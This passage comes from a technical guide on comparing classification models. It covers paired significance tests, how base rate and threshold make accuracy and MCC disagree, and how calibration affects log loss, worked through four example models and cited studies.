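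Published comparisons often rely on gaps too small to establish with their test sets. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined classification papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. The median accuracy gap was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images, but establishing a gap that small would take at least eight times as many. For 86% of the papers, they estimated a probability above 5% that the top method was not better than the runner-up. They lacked the papers' raw predictions, so they assumed how often two models are right on the same images, but the conclusion held across a range of assumptions.

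### Paired tests for the other metrics

McNemar's test works only for accuracy. The paired bootstrap works for all four metrics, and needs just a file with the true label and both models' scores for each case:

1. Draw 1,000 rows from the file at random with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric for both models on these same rows, and subtract one value from the other.
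3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% interval for the true difference.

If the interval excludes zero, the gap is larger than chance would readily produce. The method is paired because each draw uses the same rows for both models. It's best to compute all the metrics on each draw, which also shows how often two of them rank the models differently. The R package *pROC*, which uses 2,000 draws by default, resamples positives and negatives separately, so every draw from the example would contain exactly 100 positives.

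Resampling individual rows assumes they are independent, so if several come from one patient, the bootstrap should draw whole patients. In an artificial example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy is 0.857 on 700 segments from 10 participants. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 0.829 to 0.881, while resampling participants gives 0.677 to 0.916. Intervals can also be unreliable when the sample is small. Across 24 medical imaging tasks in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the metric.

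ROC AUC also has a test of its own, DeLong's, which needs no resampling. It divides the difference between the two areas by its standard error:

Z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 × Cov)

The covariance, Cov, accounts for both models being scored on the same cases. A value of Z beyond ±1.96 corresponds to p < 0.05. B and D hardly need the test because the difference between them is so small. They are 100 pairs apart, and raising the score of one of B's positives from 0.01 to 0.99 would shift 450 pairs.

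Itaya and colleagues provide formulas for confidence intervals on the difference between two models' MCCs. In their simulations with 1,000 cases and 10% positives, the 95% intervals were accurate to within about half a percentage point for models with MCCs near those in the example. If all of A's flagged cases are among B's, B's lead of 0.118 over A has an interval of 0.014 to 0.221. If all of B's flagged cases are among C's, B's lead of 0.074 over C has an interval of −0.003 to 0.151, which includes zero, so B's first place on MCC is uncertain. Itaya and colleagues also re-examined a published model for finding DNA enhancers, tested on 400 sequences. Its MCC was higher than an earlier model's, but the difference was not statistically significant, however much the two models' errors overlapped.

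All these tests assume that the models are already trained and that the test cases were not used to train them. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* states this condition for DeLong's test. Cross-validation violates it because each fold's test cases are used to train the models for the other folds. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 204 of 210 studies ignored this dependence. When the researchers compared equally good models by ten-fold cross-validation, DeLong's test gave a significant difference 21% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised the rate to 77%. The researchers recommend tests built for dependent folds, such as the corrected resampled t-test.

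### The same metric on different splits

If chance can reorder close models, the same metric should sometimes rank them differently when the data are split differently. Canay measured how often this happens by randomly splitting the data for each of the 18 imbalanced tasks into training, validation and test sets 12 times. On every split, Canay trained the same five candidates (three logistic regressions and two gradient boosting models) and ranked them by each metric on the validation data.

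Kendall's W measures how well a metric's 12 rankings agree. Add up each candidate's ranks over the splits. If the order never changes, the five sums are 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60. If the order is random, they all lie near 36. Without ties,

W = 12 × Σ(S − 36)² / [12² × (5³ − 5)]

where S is a candidate's rank sum. The leading 12 is part of the general formula, and the 12² comes from the number of splits. W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 1/12, or about 0.08, for random ones. It converts to the average Spearman correlation between two splits, (12W − 1) / 11.

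The table includes Canay's own metric, SoftMCC, which uses predicted probabilities instead of labels in the MCC formula. The last column is the average test MCC of the models each metric selected.

| Metric used for ranking | Mean W | Average correlation between two splits | Test MCC of selected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftMCC | 0.659 | 0.63 | 0.5581 |
| Brier score | 0.520 | 0.48 | 0.5612 |
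| ROC AUC | 0.519 | 0.48 | 0.5599 |
| MCC at its best threshold | 0.463 | 0.41 | 0.5626 |
| PR AUC | 0.450 | 0.40 | 0.5628 |
| F1 at its best threshold | 0.443 | 0.39 | 0.5638 |
| MCC at 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.36 | 0.5530 |

Even under ROC AUC, the most stable metric, the correlation between two splits was only 0.48, lower than the median of 0.608 between ROC AUC and log loss in the biomedical benchmark. The two figures come from different models and data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that changing the split can produce as much disagreement as changing the metric. Some of the instability comes from retraining the candidates on each split, rather than from small validation sets. Canay did not rank by accuracy, and left out log loss because it is unstable when a validation set has very few positives.

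Stability didn't lead to better choices. SoftMCC's selections had a lower average test MCC than those of five of the other six metrics, and the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing was with F1, whose selections scored higher. A stable ranking can even be uninformative. Canay ranked models only by how spread out their probabilities were, without using the true labels, and still got a W of 0.602. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), ROC AUC's rankings of six models varied least across 156 datasets with different base rates, but that stability alone doesn't show that the rankings are informative or lead to better choices.

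### Which gaps to ignore and which to pursue

A gap larger than the sum of the two models' margins of error is clear without further testing, however much their errors overlap, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors. A smaller gap needs a paired test. If that test can't exclude a difference of zero, the data don't establish which model is better on that metric, though the models may still differ.

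Applied to the worked example, with one model's flagged cases assumed to lie inside the other's where the overlap matters, this gives the following leaders:

| Pair | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | unclear | B, narrowly | B | unclear |
| A and C | A | unclear | C | unclear |
| A and D | unclear | unclear | D | D |
| B and C | B | unclear | C | unclear |
| B and D | unclear | B, narrowly | unclear | D |
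| C and D | D | unclear | C | D |

A disagreement between two metrics is worth pursuing only if both leads are clear and point in opposite directions, as they do on accuracy and ROC AUC whenever C is compared with another model. A's lead over D on accuracy is unclear, while D leads clearly on ROC AUC and log loss, so nothing in the table favours A over D. B and D are a borderline case. The table contains 24 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass a 5% test even if the models were equally good, so B's narrow leads on MCC need confirmation on more data.

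A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. With 100,000 cases in the same proportions, A alone would be right on 1,000 and D alone on 800. The p-value would be far below 0.001, but A's accuracy would still be 0.002 higher than D's.

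## Checking class balance and threshold: why accuracy and MCC part ways

The baseline in the worked example flags nobody, yet its accuracy is 0.900. Model C finds 90 of the 100 positives, and its accuracy is only 0.790. To see why, start from the baseline's labels and let a model flag some cases. Each true positive corrects an error, and each false positive creates one, so

Accuracy = share of negatives + (TP − FP) / n

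Model A gains 20 − 2 = 18 correct labels over the baseline, D gains 16 and B gains 10, but C loses 110. Flagging a group of cases raises accuracy only if more than half of the group is positive. With a base rate of 0.1, few groups are mostly positive, so accuracy tends to favour models that flag very little.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early case of this problem. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted tornadoes 100 times, with 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he made 44 more errors than the constant forecast. But he correctly predicted 28 of the 51 occasions when a tornado occurred, while the constant forecast would have missed all 51.

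Reports should give accuracy alongside the share of cases in the larger class. A model whose accuracy is below that share makes more errors than always predicting the larger class, but it may still be useful. In an artificial example from Baygin and colleagues with 1% positives, labelling every case negative gives an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives has an accuracy of 0.949.

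### MCC as a function of the two rates

The surplus of true positives and the divisor that make up MCC both follow from the base rate and the model's true and false positive rates. Let p be the base rate and q the share of cases flagged. Then TP = n × p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, and q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the surplus and the divisor gives

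Surplus = n × p × (TPR − q) = n × p(1 − p) × (TPR − FPR)

Divisor = n × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

and dividing one by the other gives

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) reaches the same formula in a different way. The first factor measures how much more often the model flags positives than negatives. The second depends on how the share of cases flagged compares with the base rate, and is 1 when the two are equal. At a base rate of 0.1, it is above 1 for a model that flags less than 10% of cases and below 1 for one that flags between 10% and 90%.

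| Model | TPR − FPR | Share flagged | Second factor | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.198 | 0.022 | 2.045 | 0.404 |
| B | 0.544 | 0.110 | 0.959 | 0.522 |
| C | 0.678 | 0.290 | 0.661 | 0.448 |
| D | 0.267 | 0.040 | 1.531 | 0.408 |

Model C separates the classes best, as measured by the first factor, but it flags almost three times as many cases as there are positives, so the second factor lowers its MCC by a third. Model A flags so few cases that its MCC is twice its first factor.

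### Models that flag equally many cases

Suppose two models, tested on the same data, flag the same number of cases, F. Each model's false positives number F − TP, and its true negatives number n − P − FP, so its correct labels add up to

TP + TN = n − P − F + 2 × TP

Since n, P and F are the same for both models, the one with more true positives has the higher accuracy. It also has the higher MCC, because the numerator is TP − P × F / n and the divisor is the same for both. The two metrics therefore rank these models identically, and **accuracy and MCC can disagree about two models only if the models flag different numbers of cases.**

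A flags 22 cases and B flags 110. Of B's 88 additional flags, 40 (45%) are true positives and 48 are false positives, so A classifies eight more cases correctly. For B to have the higher accuracy, more than half of the 88 would have to be positive, but for B to have the higher MCC, 29 would be enough. The two metrics therefore rank the models differently whenever 29 to 43 of the 88 are positive. Which requirement makes more sense depends on how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative, as discussed under "The error costs each metric assumes".

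The proof also suggests a practical check, which is to set the models' thresholds so that they all flag the same number of cases. The table shows how many true positives each model would then have. When a model would flag only some of the cases with tied scores, the table assumes they are chosen at random, so some entries are expected values.

| Cases flagged | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
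| 22 | 20 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.4 | A |
| 40 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 25 | 28 | D |
| 110 | 27.2 | 60 | 55.7 | 42 | B |
| 290 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 90 | 71.6 | C |

Within each row, accuracy and MCC rank the same model first. Which model that is changes from row to row, and each model comes first in the row that matches the number of cases it flags at a threshold of 0.5. So the two metrics disagree only about how many cases to flag. If a clinic can follow up 110 patients, for example, B is the best choice on these figures by either metric.

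### Moving the threshold

Raising Model C's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves just the 80 cases with a score of 0.95 flagged.

| Model C's threshold | TP | FP | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 200 | 0.790 | 0.448 | 0.879 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.920 | 0.516 | 0.879 |

C moves from last place on accuracy to first, and its MCC almost reaches B's 0.522, although the model and its scores haven't changed. C's accuracy was poor because its scores are too high, which made 0.5 a bad threshold, as "Checking the probabilities" explains. But C now misses 50 positives instead of 10, so the new threshold could be worse in practice if, for example, the positives are cancers.

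Changing the threshold would not improve the other models. A and B each use only two scores, so every threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.99 gives the same labels. Lowering D's threshold to 0.2 would find 70 positives but produce 180 false alarms, reducing its accuracy to 0.790 and its MCC to 0.346. With each model at its best threshold, C leads A on accuracy by two cases and B leads C on MCC by 0.006, but both leads are too small to distinguish from chance.

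Baygin and colleagues applied five common rules for choosing a threshold to one model's scores on data with 10% positives. The rules included keeping the threshold at 0.5, maximising the F1 score and finding at least 95% of the positives. The thresholds ranged from 0.28 to 0.568. The accuracy calculated from their published rates ranged from about 0.82 to 0.94, and the MCC from about 0.51 to 0.71. Two models in a results table can easily differ by less than these ranges.

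They chose the thresholds on validation data and measured performance on a separate test set, because choosing a threshold by its test result makes a model look better than it is. Model C's threshold of 0.9 was chosen by looking at the test cases, so a fair comparison would need new ones.

### Moving the base rate

The base rate of a test set often depends on how someone happened to collect the data. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset in which doctors supply their patients' records and researchers add healthy controls. The number of controls then determines the base rate, which may differ greatly from the rate among the people who will take the test.

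To see what a different mix would do, keep each model's true and false positive rates fixed and change p. This assumes that the positives and negatives are of the same kinds as before, only in different proportions. MCC follows from the formula above, and accuracy becomes a weighted average of the two classes:

Accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

| Model | Accuracy at 1% | at 10% | at 50% | MCC at 1% | at 10% | at 50% | ROC AUC at any base rate |
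|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0.918 | 0.599 | 0.304 | 0.404 | 0.328 | 0.599 |
| B | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.772 | 0.226 | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.772 |
| C | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.160 | 0.448 | 0.683 | 0.879 |
| D | 0.980 | 0.916 | 0.633 | 0.211 | 0.408 | 0.377 | 0.773 |

A ranks first on both accuracy and MCC when 1% of cases are positive, and C ranks first on both when 50% are. The two metrics rank A and B differently only at base rates between about 3.5%, where B overtakes A on MCC, and about 11.8%, where B overtakes A on accuracy. The example's 10% base rate falls within this range. For B and C, the metrics disagree between about 24.5% and 35.7%.

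MCC depends on the base rate, even though people often recommend it for imbalanced data. At 10% positives, B has a higher MCC than C (0.522 to 0.448), but at 50% C is ahead, 0.683 to 0.580. This happens because false alarms increase as negatives become more common. With 1% positives, about 96% of the cases C flags would be false alarms.

ROC AUC doesn't change with class balance, because it compares one random positive with one random negative, however many there are of each. Baygin and colleagues checked this by copying every negative in a balanced test set until there were 99 times as many. The base rate fell from 50% to 1%, and ROC AUC stayed at 0.866.

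Comparing MCC across test sets with different base rates can therefore mislead. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts the activity of compounds, and its developers then exclude those too unlike the training data. The true positive rate rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and the true negative rate from 0.85 to 0.89, but MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the exclusions raise the base rate from 60% to 90%. Guesné and colleagues suggest computing a "balanced MCC", the formula's value at a base rate of p = 0.5, which rises from 0.538 to 0.610 in this example.

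Assuming fixed rates is a simplification when models are retrained for each base rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* retrained models on reoffending data resampled to base rates from 8% to 83%. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate fell almost to 0 at the lowest base rates. Accuracy was lowest when the classes were about equal and rose towards both extremes, while MCC did the reverse. As the data became more imbalanced, the models found a smaller share of the rarer class, but someone who saw only the accuracies might conclude that they were getting better.

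### A lower MCC is not by itself a worse verdict

Liu and colleagues use two imbalanced datasets to warn against relying on accuracy. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict which bank customers would accept an offer and which credit card holders would default.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ROC AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.903 | 0.916 | 0.446 |
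| Credit Card Default | 0.815 | 0.757 | 0.385 |

They conclude that MCC shows a weakness that accuracy and ROC AUC do not, and that the strong results are partly due to the many true negatives. Part of this is right. About 11.7% of the customers in the public Bank Marketing data accepted the offer, so predicting "no" for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.883. About 22.1% of the card holders defaulted, so the same baseline there is 0.779. The random forest beats both baselines by less than four percentage points. Its accuracy and MCC, combined with the base rate, imply that it finds roughly 38% of the positives in the first dataset and 36% in the second.

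However, the gap between 0.903 and 0.446 doesn't show this, because the two numbers are on different scales. A model that labels 90% of each class correctly on balanced data has an accuracy of 0.9 and an MCC of 0.8, even though its accuracy hides no weakness.

The argument about true negatives also doesn't apply to ROC AUC, which stays the same when more negatives of the same kind are added. A ROC AUC of 0.916 and a true positive rate of 38% suggest that the model ranks customers well but 0.5 is too high a threshold to find most buyers. A lower threshold would find more buyers but also produce more false alarms.

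### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman argue that every scientific field should prefer MCC to accuracy and the F1 score for evaluating two-class predictions. In one of their invented examples, a classifier is tested on 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. It flags 90 of the patients and all 9 healthy people as sick.

| TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

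Accuracy and F1 both look excellent, even though the classifier can't recognise healthy people at all. MCC is close to 0. Comparing the classifier with a baseline that flags everyone would also have revealed the problem, because that baseline is right 91% of the time and has the same F1 of 0.95. But readers often see results without a baseline, and MCC has a fixed reference point of 0 that needs no extra row in the table.

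Another weakness of F1 is that it ignores true negatives, so its value depends on the choice of positive class. Baygin and colleagues show this with a confusion matrix of 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives. F1 is 0.727, but swapping the positive and negative classes raises it to 0.984. MCC is 0.715 either way.

Chicco and colleagues make a more general argument in the 2021 paper. Four rates describe a confusion matrix: the shares of positives and of negatives that the model labels correctly, and the shares of its positive and of its negative labels that are correct. An MCC close to 1 guarantees that all four are high, while a high accuracy or F1 guarantees only two of them. This is a strong reason to trust a high MCC. It is less helpful for middling values such as those in the worked example, where at least one rate must be low but you can't tell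 which from MCC alone. For instance, B's MCC of 0.522 reflects a true positive rate of 0.60 and a precision of 0.55, while both rates for the negatives are above 0.94.

The recommendation has spread to medical imaging. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes MCC as a robust metric that addresses class imbalance. The guidance warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on the base rate, but doesn't include MCC in that warning.

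### Objections concerning imbalance

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reports that MCC deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and concludes that it is unsuitable there, disputing the idea that it works for classes of very different sizes. The deterioration also follows from the formula. Baygin and colleagues calculate that, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, MCC falls from 0.704 at 50% positives to 0.074 at 0.1%.

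Whether this is a defect depends on where the base rate comes from. If one person in 1,000 will have the disease when the test is in use, a test with those rates produces about 125 false alarms for every patient it finds, and the low MCC reflects a real problem for whoever has to follow up those alarms. If the rate is an accident of data collection, the low MCC is a poor guide to how the test would perform in use.

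A model can do better than guessing and still have a low MCC, even with a realistic base rate. Chicco and colleagues describe a classifier with an MCC of 0.136 that flags 99% of positives and 5% of negatives when about one case in 1,000 is positive. Only about 2% of the cases it flags are positive, but a case it doesn't flag is almost certainly negative, so it could be useful for initial screening. They advise against using MCC to judge how close a classifier is to guessing, or to compare classifiers tested on data with different base rates.

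Extreme rarity also affects the choice of threshold. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) lowered the base rate from one in 100 to one in a million and looked for the threshold with the highest MCC. For a moderately good model, the best threshold ranged from 0.532 to 0.992. Some movement is reasonable, since rarer positives mean more false alarms at any fixed threshold. But a threshold tuned for MCC at one base rate may therefore be badly wrong at another.

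*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* argues more broadly that the size of an MCC is hard to interpret in practice and that its advocates may overstate its potential. The worked example partly supports this. A and D have almost the same MCC (0.404 and 0.408), but D flags nearly twice as many cases and has six times as many false alarms.

These objections to MCC aren't reasons to prefer accuracy, which also depends on the base rate. On a single test set with a realistic base rate, MCC has the advantage that a model can't score well by ignoring the rarer class.

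### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Results tables sometimes include two other metrics that people use for imbalanced data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the model labels correctly:

Balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Guesné and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy is the accuracy the model would have at a base rate of 50%, so the accuracies in the 50% column above are also the four models' balanced accuracies. Rescaling balanced accuracy to run from −1 to 1 gives TPR − FPR, which is also called informedness or Youden's index and is the first factor in the MCC formula.

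Balanced accuracy, MCC and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance, can all be calculated from the same quantity, the surplus of true positives divided by n. They differ only in what that quantity is then divided by.

| Metric | Divisor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR − FPR | p(1 − p) | 0.198 | 0.544 | 0.678 | 0.267 |
| MCC | √[p(1 − q) × q(1 − p)] | 0.404 | 0.522 | 0.448 | 0.408 |
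| Kappa | [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] / 2 | 0.303 | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.364 |

The first divisor is the same for every model on a test set, so the number of cases a model flags affects balanced accuracy only through the two rates. C scores highest on it by a wide margin. MCC divides by the geometric mean of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p), and kappa divides by their ordinary average. The geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their average, so kappa is never further from 0 than MCC. The two metrics are equal when the share flagged equals the base rate, which is nearly true of B. Kappa is lower than MCC for models that flag far more or far fewer cases than there are positives, such as A and C.

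MCC and kappa usually rank models similarly, but not always. If the base rate in the worked example were 8% instead of 10%, C would have a higher MCC than D (0.411 vs. 0.395) but a lower kappa (0.320 vs. 0.360).

Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of their 2020 comparison, partly because it is very sensitive to the numbers of positive cases and positive labels. MCC shares much of this sensitivity. Baygin and colleagues compare two confusion matrices with an accuracy of 0.85, one with classes of similar size and one with 85% positives. Kappa falls from 0.700 in the first to 0.318 in the second, and MCC from 0.701 to 0.327. Both drops are justified, because labelling every case in the second dataset positive would also give an accuracy of 0.85.

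Finley's tornado forecasts show how much these metrics can differ in value. Within months of their publication, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed TPR − FPR as a better measure and calculated it as 0.523. M. H. Doolittle proposed the square of what is now called MCC, 90 years before Matthews, and got 0.142, which corresponds to an MCC of 0.377. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives 0.36 for kappa, which weather forecasters call the Heidke skill score. Finley's forecasts score higher than a constant "no tornado" forecast on all of these measures, but not on accuracy.

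A model can also rank first on balanced accuracy and last on MCC. When Chicco and colleagues tested four classifiers on the colon cancer data, naive Bayes had the highest balanced accuracy (0.722) and the lowest MCC (0.408). But the highest MCC was only 0.447, and each test set had about 12 patients, so the MCC ranking could easily be due to chance.

A 2019 analysis of class imbalance by Luque and colleagues supports both TPR − FPR and MCC, for different purposes. Guesné and colleagues cite it for the finding that TPR − FPR is among the measures least affected by imbalance. Canay cites it in support of using MCC when errors as well as successes must count. Chicco and colleagues similarly recommend different metrics for different purposes: MCC by default, but balanced accuracy for comparing classifiers across datasets, or when recognising the true classes matters more than being able to trust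 the predicted labels.

Balanced accuracy still assumes a base rate, namely 50%, which is rarely the one in use. A better option, if someone can estimate the real base rate, is to put it into the formulas for accuracy and MCC along with each model's true and false positive rates. For a population with 30% positives, the models in the worked example would have these values:

| Model | Accuracy at 30% | MCC at 30% |
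|---|---|---|
| A | 0.758 | 0.377 |
| B | 0.841 | 0.603 |
| C | 0.814 | 0.628 |
| D | 0.775 | 0.420 |

Model A had the highest accuracy in the original results but now ranks last on both metrics. The choice is between B and C, which differ mainly in the share of cases they flag, about 22% for B and 43% for C.

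## Checking the probabilities: how overconfidence ruins log loss and leaves the other metrics unchanged

Log loss is the only one of the four metrics that depends on the exact values of the probabilities, so a model can do badly on it even if its labels and ranking are good. When a model scores poorly on log loss but does well on the other metrics, the next step is to check whether its probabilities match how often the outcomes occurred.

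### The price of a confident error

A positive with a score of 0.4 has a log loss of 0.92, and one with a score of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.61. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy and MCC count both as the same error. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces log loss by only 0.095 if the example is positive, but increases it by 2.303 if the example is negative. The higher score therefore lowers average log loss only if more than 96% of the examples that receive it are positive.

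Models A and B score every case either 0.99 or 0.01. They get 8% to 9% of cases wrong, and those errors account for about 98% of their log loss.

Changing only Model D's confidence isolates the effect of overconfidence. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above 0.5 and negative below it. Doubling the log-odds leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves every other score further from 0.5, without changing the order of the scores or moving any across the 0.5 threshold.

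| D's log-odds multiplied by | D's scores | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.604, 0.333, 0.170 | 0.916 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.326 |
| 1 (the example) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.04 | 0.916 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.845, 0.059, 0.0017 | 0.916 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 0.927, 0.015, 0.00007 | 0.916 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.498 |

Doubling D's log-odds makes its log loss worse than the baseline's 0.325, and tripling them moves D from first place to last. The other three metrics don't change. Halving the log-odds also makes log loss worse, but as the multiplier shrinks towards 0, every score approaches 0.5 and log loss only approaches 0.693. Overconfidence can increase log loss without limit.

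Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would make even patients at extremely high risk look safe, but the model's ROC AUC would still be 0.91.

### Comparing scores with observed frequencies

To check calibration, group the cases by score and compare each score with the share of cases in the group that are positive.

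| Model | Score | Cases | Observed share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 22 | 0.909 |
| A | 0.01 | 978 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.99 | 110 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.01 | 890 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.95 | 80 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.6 | 210 | 0.190 |
| C | 0.2 | 710 | 0.014 |
| D | 0.7 | 40 | 0.700 |
| D | 0.2 | 210 | 0.200 |
| D | 0.04 | 750 | 0.040 |

D is perfectly calibrated on these cases. A and B are overconfident at both ends of the scale. For example, little more than half of the cases that B scores at 0.99 are positive. C's scores are instead all too high.

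A quicker check compares a model's average score with the base rate of 0.1. The averages are 0.032 for A, 0.118 for B, 0.344 for C and 0.100 for D. C's average is clearly far too high, but B's looks almost fine because its errors in the two directions nearly cancel out.

Real models usually give almost every case its own score, so people sort the cases by score into perhaps ten bins and plot the share of positives in each bin against its average score. This plot is called a calibration curve or reliability diagram. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal.

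### The part of log loss that recalibration can remove

Log loss is the sum of two parts. Suppose that a group of n_g cases has the score s, and that a share q of them are positive. With n cases in total,

Calibration part = Σ (n_g / n) × [q × ln(q / s) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − s))]

Remaining part = −Σ (n_g / n) × [q × ln q + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)]

The calibration part is 0 when every score equals its group's observed share of positives, and positive otherwise. The remaining part, which statisticians call the refinement error, doesn't contain s and depends only on how well the model separates the cases into groups with different shares of positives.

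Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the refinement error is the lowest log loss that any remapping of the scores can achieve. The calibration part is therefore the improvement available without retraining the model. Replacing each score in the example with its group's observed share gives:

| Model | Log loss | Calibration part | Log loss after recalibration |
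|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | 0.103 | 0.284 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.185 | 0.239 |
| C | 0.441 | 0.233 | 0.208 |
| D | 0.255 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Baseline | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

Recalibration moves C from last place to first on log loss, and C still leads on ROC AUC. More than half of the calibration part of C's log loss comes from the 710 cases with a score of 0.2, of which only 1.4% are positive. All four models now beat the baseline. Perfect recalibration on the same cases can never leave a model with a worse log loss than the baseline, because it could always remap every score to the base rate.

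A model's log loss alone doesn't show how much of it comes from poor calibration and how much from weak separation of the classes. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide warns that a model with a lower log loss or Brier score than another may be worse calibrated but much better at telling the classes apart. If A's log loss of 0.387 had come from weak separation, recalibration would not have helped.

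### Recalibrating on separate data

The figures above are optimistic because they use the same cases to recalibrate the scores and to test them. The bias is small, around 0.003 at most, because each model has only two or three scores to correct. But if every case had its own score, replacing each score with its observed outcome would give a perfect log loss of 0 and probabilities that were useless for new cases. C's lead of 0.047 over D needs a paired test because it is smaller than the two models' combined margins of error.

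Recalibration needs labelled cases that are in neither the training set nor the test set. The scikit-learn guide explains that a model does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a correction learned from the training cases leaves the probabilities too close to 0 and 1. When data are scarce, cross-validation can score each case with a model that was not trained on it.

There are three common methods, which differ in how freely they can change the scores.

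- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration data. A value above 1 makes the model less confident.
- Platt scaling, also called sigmoid calibration, fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B)), where f is the model's raw output. If f is the log-odds, A stretches or shrinks them and B shifts them all up or down.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it also overfits more easily. The guide suggests using it with more than about 1,000 calibration cases.

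Fitted to the example's own cases, with Platt scaling applied to the log-odds, the methods give these log losses:

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.303 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| C | 0.441 | 0.430 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| D | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

D still wins after temperature scaling, but C wins after either of the other methods. Temperature scaling works well for A (T is about 1.9) because A is overconfident by a similar amount in both directions. It hardly helps C, whose scores all need to come down. Only 19% of the cases with a score of 0.6 are positive, but no temperature can move that score below 0.5.

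This limitation is also why temperature scaling leaves accuracy and MCC unchanged at a threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can move scores across the threshold. After either one, C flags only its 80 highest-scoring cases, the same as raising its original threshold to 0.9. Temperature and Platt scaling leave ROC AUC unchanged as long as the fitted curve rises with the score, but isotonic regression can change it slightly by giving different scores the same value.

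### A decision tree that never doubts itself

Liu and colleagues compared a single decision tree with a random forest on Car Evaluation, a dataset of 1,728 cars in four classes, and found that the metrics disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9167 | 3.0035 |
| Random forest | 0.9039 | 0.3350 |

The tree is slightly more accurate, but its log loss is nine times as high. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the tree's extreme overconfidence when it is wrong. The exact figure results from how the software handles probabilities of 0.

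A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves by applying a series of tests to them. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the probability it gives a class is the share of training cases in the leaf that belong to that class. Unless someone limits its growth, a tree usually keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class. Every probability is then 0 or 1, and a single error should make log loss infinite.

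Software avoids this by clipping, or replacing 0 with a tiny positive number. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *log_loss* uses the machine precision of the probabilities, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for double-precision numbers. Each error then has a loss of −ln(2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) = 36.04, and each correct label has almost none. The tree's error rate is 0.0833, so its log loss is 0.0833 × 36.04 = 3.00, which matches the reported value.

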